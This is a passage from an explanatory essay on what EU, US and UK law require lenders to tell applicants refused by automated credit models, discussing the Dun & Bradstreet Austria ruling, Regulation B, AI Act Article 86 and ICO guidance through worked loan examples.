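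More simply, the bank can treat any change the language model suggests as a guess, run the model on the altered application several times, and tell B only about changes that reliably lead to approval.

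## What the law requires a person to be told

Applicants whom the bank refuses usually can't choose what kind of explanation they get. In Austria, EU data protection law entitles them to an account of how an automated system used their data. In the United States, credit law entitles them to the main reasons for the refusal, and the bank could comply with the single word "income".

### A refusal over ten euros a month

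The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The most detailed ruling on what this means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that anything more than it had already told her was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting".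 In 2019 a federal court decided that CK could not understand from this how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the score.

CK won, but she learned nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had added nothing since. What it had told her was also hard to square with the refusal, since it showed that she had very good credit standing. CK sued again, and this time the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

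- the personal data that went into the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the precise intervals within which different data for the same factor receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

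The intervals would be useful to the bank's applicants. In the loan model, all incomes below 30 have the same effect, as do all incomes from 30 to 200 and all those above 200. B could see that a raise from 28 to 29 would not help, but a raise to 30 would. C would learn about the upper limit. But the expert's list suits a system that gives points for each factor separately. In a neural network, the effect of an income of 28 may depend on every other feature, so there may be no fixed intervals to disclose.

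### What the court decided

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much explanation the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice answered that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let her tell which of her data the system used. The court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons. A company can't avoid the duty by saying its calculations are complex.

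The court said in paragraph 59 that sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. In paragraph 62, it said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Counterfactual explanations provide this kind of information, but because the court said only "could", companies are free to explain their decisions in other ways.

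The court did not rule separately on the expert's intervals. They seem compatible with both paragraphs, at least when there are few of them, because they show which variations would matter and are much shorter than a full description of the system.

The words "actually applied" may prove the most demanding part of the judgment. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the rating that led to the refusal, even though it had told CK something quite different. A bank that used a language model and passed on the model's own explanation would be in a weak position, because it would have little evidence that the stated reasons had led to the decision.

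If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, but the court held that the GDPR does not allow this. CK therefore has no automatic right to the list of other people's scores, but a judge could examine it for her.

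### The principal reasons in US credit law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for ...". A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

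The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any principal reason, even one that applicants will find puzzling, such as "age of automobile". But the CFPB says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

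This last concession means that B and C could receive identical notices, giving only "income" as the reason.

Lenders also have some choice about which reasons count as principal. For scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable methods, and will accept others that give substantially similar results. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These averages work like the baseline in feature attribution, and the choice can change the answer. In the alternative loan model, which approves applicants if income minus twice the debt is at least 20, income adds points and debt subtracts them. With invented averages, B's case might look like this:

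| | Points for income | Points for debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 28 | −20 | 8 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | −10 | 25 |

Compared with people who barely passed, B is 12 points short on income and level on debt, so the notice would cite income. Compared with all applicants, B is 7 points short on income and 10 short on debt, so the notice would cite debt first. Either notice would follow the official method.

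### Guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use models so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. A footnote adds that lenders who rely on explanation methods that approximate a model after the fact must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for models that are hard to interpret.

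The CFPB withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with 66 other documents. It gave general reasons in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It wanted to reduce the burden on companies, was cutting back enforcement, and thought that much of its past guidance went beyond the law. It raised no specific objection to the guidance on complex models, and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

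The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders with complex models must still give applicants specific reasons for a refusal. It did remove an official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from this duty, and lenders may also have less reason to fear federal enforcement. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns refusal notices.

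One of those changes could make a notice less useful, though. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the regulator no longer considers the Act to cover practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. An applicant whose notice gave "postcode" as the reason would find it harder to argue under Regulation B that postcodes are a proxy for race.

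Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to tell customers clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect them. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that they will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan, and offer a way to correct mistakes. B could then spot a typing error in the recorded income, but would not learn how much income was needed to get the loan.

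### What A and B would learn

The table applies three of these approaches to the original loan model.

| Explanation | What B learns | What A learns |
|---|---|---|
| US list of principal reasons | "Income" | "Income" and "debt" |
| Variation in the data, as the EU court suggested | Approval at an income of 30 | Approval at an income of 30 and a debt of 20 |
| The Austrian expert's intervals | Incomes below 30 have the same effect, as do those from 30 to 200 and those above 200 | The same, and also that the effect of debt changes above 20 |

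The list is good enough for B. It says "income" without giving the threshold, but B will probably guess that a higher income would help, and B has nothing else to fix. A's refusal was overdetermined, so although the list is accurate, A can't tell from it whether fixing one problem would be enough. Like A's feature scores, the list would be the same under the more lenient model, where one change is enough.

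A's notice might not mention both income and debt. If the bank's program stops after A fails the income check, a list limited to factors "actually considered or scored" would contain only income. The CFPB's comments take this approach to a similar case, in which a lender scores applications and then has staff review those that pass. People who fail the scoring stage receive reasons from that stage alone. A might spend two years raising the household income, apply again, and receive a second accurate notice that lists debt.

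The EU court's suggestion works better for A, but only if the bank varies both features together. If the bank varied them one at a time, it would find no change that led to approval, and A might conclude that the bank would never lend to them. The judgment's phrase "a variation in the personal data" is broad enough to include joint changes but doesn't require a company to look for them.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

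The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply when no human is meaningfully involved. If an employee at the bank reads the model's output and then refuses A, A may have to rely on a newer right, in Article 86 of the AI Act. This article covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from a trade association, confirms that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

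According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the person can ask the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it supplements the GDPR. For A, the main elements would presumably be income and debt. It's unclear from the wording whether the bank would also have to tell A the thresholds, or that both income and debt need to change.

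It is hard to say when this right begins. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed much of the AI Act. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. For credit scoring and the other uses in the same list, these rules apply only from 2 December 2027.

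Article 86 therefore formally applies, but it covers high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply yet. A could argue that the article refers directly to the list of uses, which already exists. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The bank's reading seems slightly stronger, because the article requires a system to be both "high-risk" and on the list. Until a court decides, A can count on the right only from 2 December 2027.

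### The UK regulator's six types of explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published more practical advice. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types:

| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Rationale | the reasons for the decision, in plain language |
| Responsibility | who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
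| Data | what data went into the decision, and what data trained and tested the model |
| Fairness | steps against bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment |
| Safety and performance | how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is |
| Impact | the effects on the person and on society |

Each of the six types of explanation can cover how the system is built and run or the outcome of a particular decision. The types come from ICO guidance on how to meet legal duties, and the ICO accepts that a person may not need all six.

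A would benefit from the section on rationale, where the ICO asks organisations to find out which features, interactions and parameters mattered most. If an explanation mentioned the interaction between income and debt, A could learn that either problem alone is enough for a refusal. The ICO also suggests, under "impact", explaining how a change in someone's behaviour would have led to a better outcome.

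The ICO suggests that an organisation could show fairness by checking whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity would have received the same decision. This works when ethnicity was the only obstacle, but it would fail for McDonnell's applicant P, whose short contract and ethnicity were each enough for a refusal. A person of another ethnicity with the same short contract would also have been refused, so the comparison would wrongly reassure P. The lender would have to compare two people of different ethnicities with longer contracts to find the discrimination.

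### Whether anyone must tell C that the case was unfamiliar

None of these rules expressly obliges the bank to tell C that an income of 250 lies outside the model's training data.

US law offers C the least. The reasons in a notice must relate to factors that the system scored, and being unlike earlier borrowers is not such a factor unless the system checks for it. The bank may choose to add an out-of-distribution warning. Article 86 of the EU AI Act mentions the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but not the data behind the model.

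C has a better argument under the GDPR. The Court of Justice interpreted the right as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, and linked it to people's ability to contest decisions. One of the best grounds C could have for contesting the refusal is that the model's training data included no one with a similar income, so a court might well consider that fact relevant. But CK's case did not raise this question, and the court did not mention training data in its judgment.

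The ICO's guidance comes closest to requiring a warning. Under "safety and performance", it advises organisations to assure people that the system operated reliably for their specific decision, and to show how uncertain the result is. A bank could hardly give C that assurance honestly. The guidance on data also says that when a system measures how far someone is from other people, as some fraud detectors do, the result may need explaining. This applies only when the distance is the system's output, and the loan model doesn't calculate it.

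Those who deploy a system can expect to be told more. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, relevant information about the training data. For credit scoring, the EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027. The ICO also wants staff who use a system to understand its limitations, including its error rates and the statistical uncertainty of its results.

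If the bank bought its model from a developer, its staff might therefore learn that the training data contained no incomes above 150. They could use this to send C's application to a human reviewer, but the developer's duty to inform the bank does not entitle C to the same information. If the bank built the model itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and it might never share the information with anyone outside the bank.
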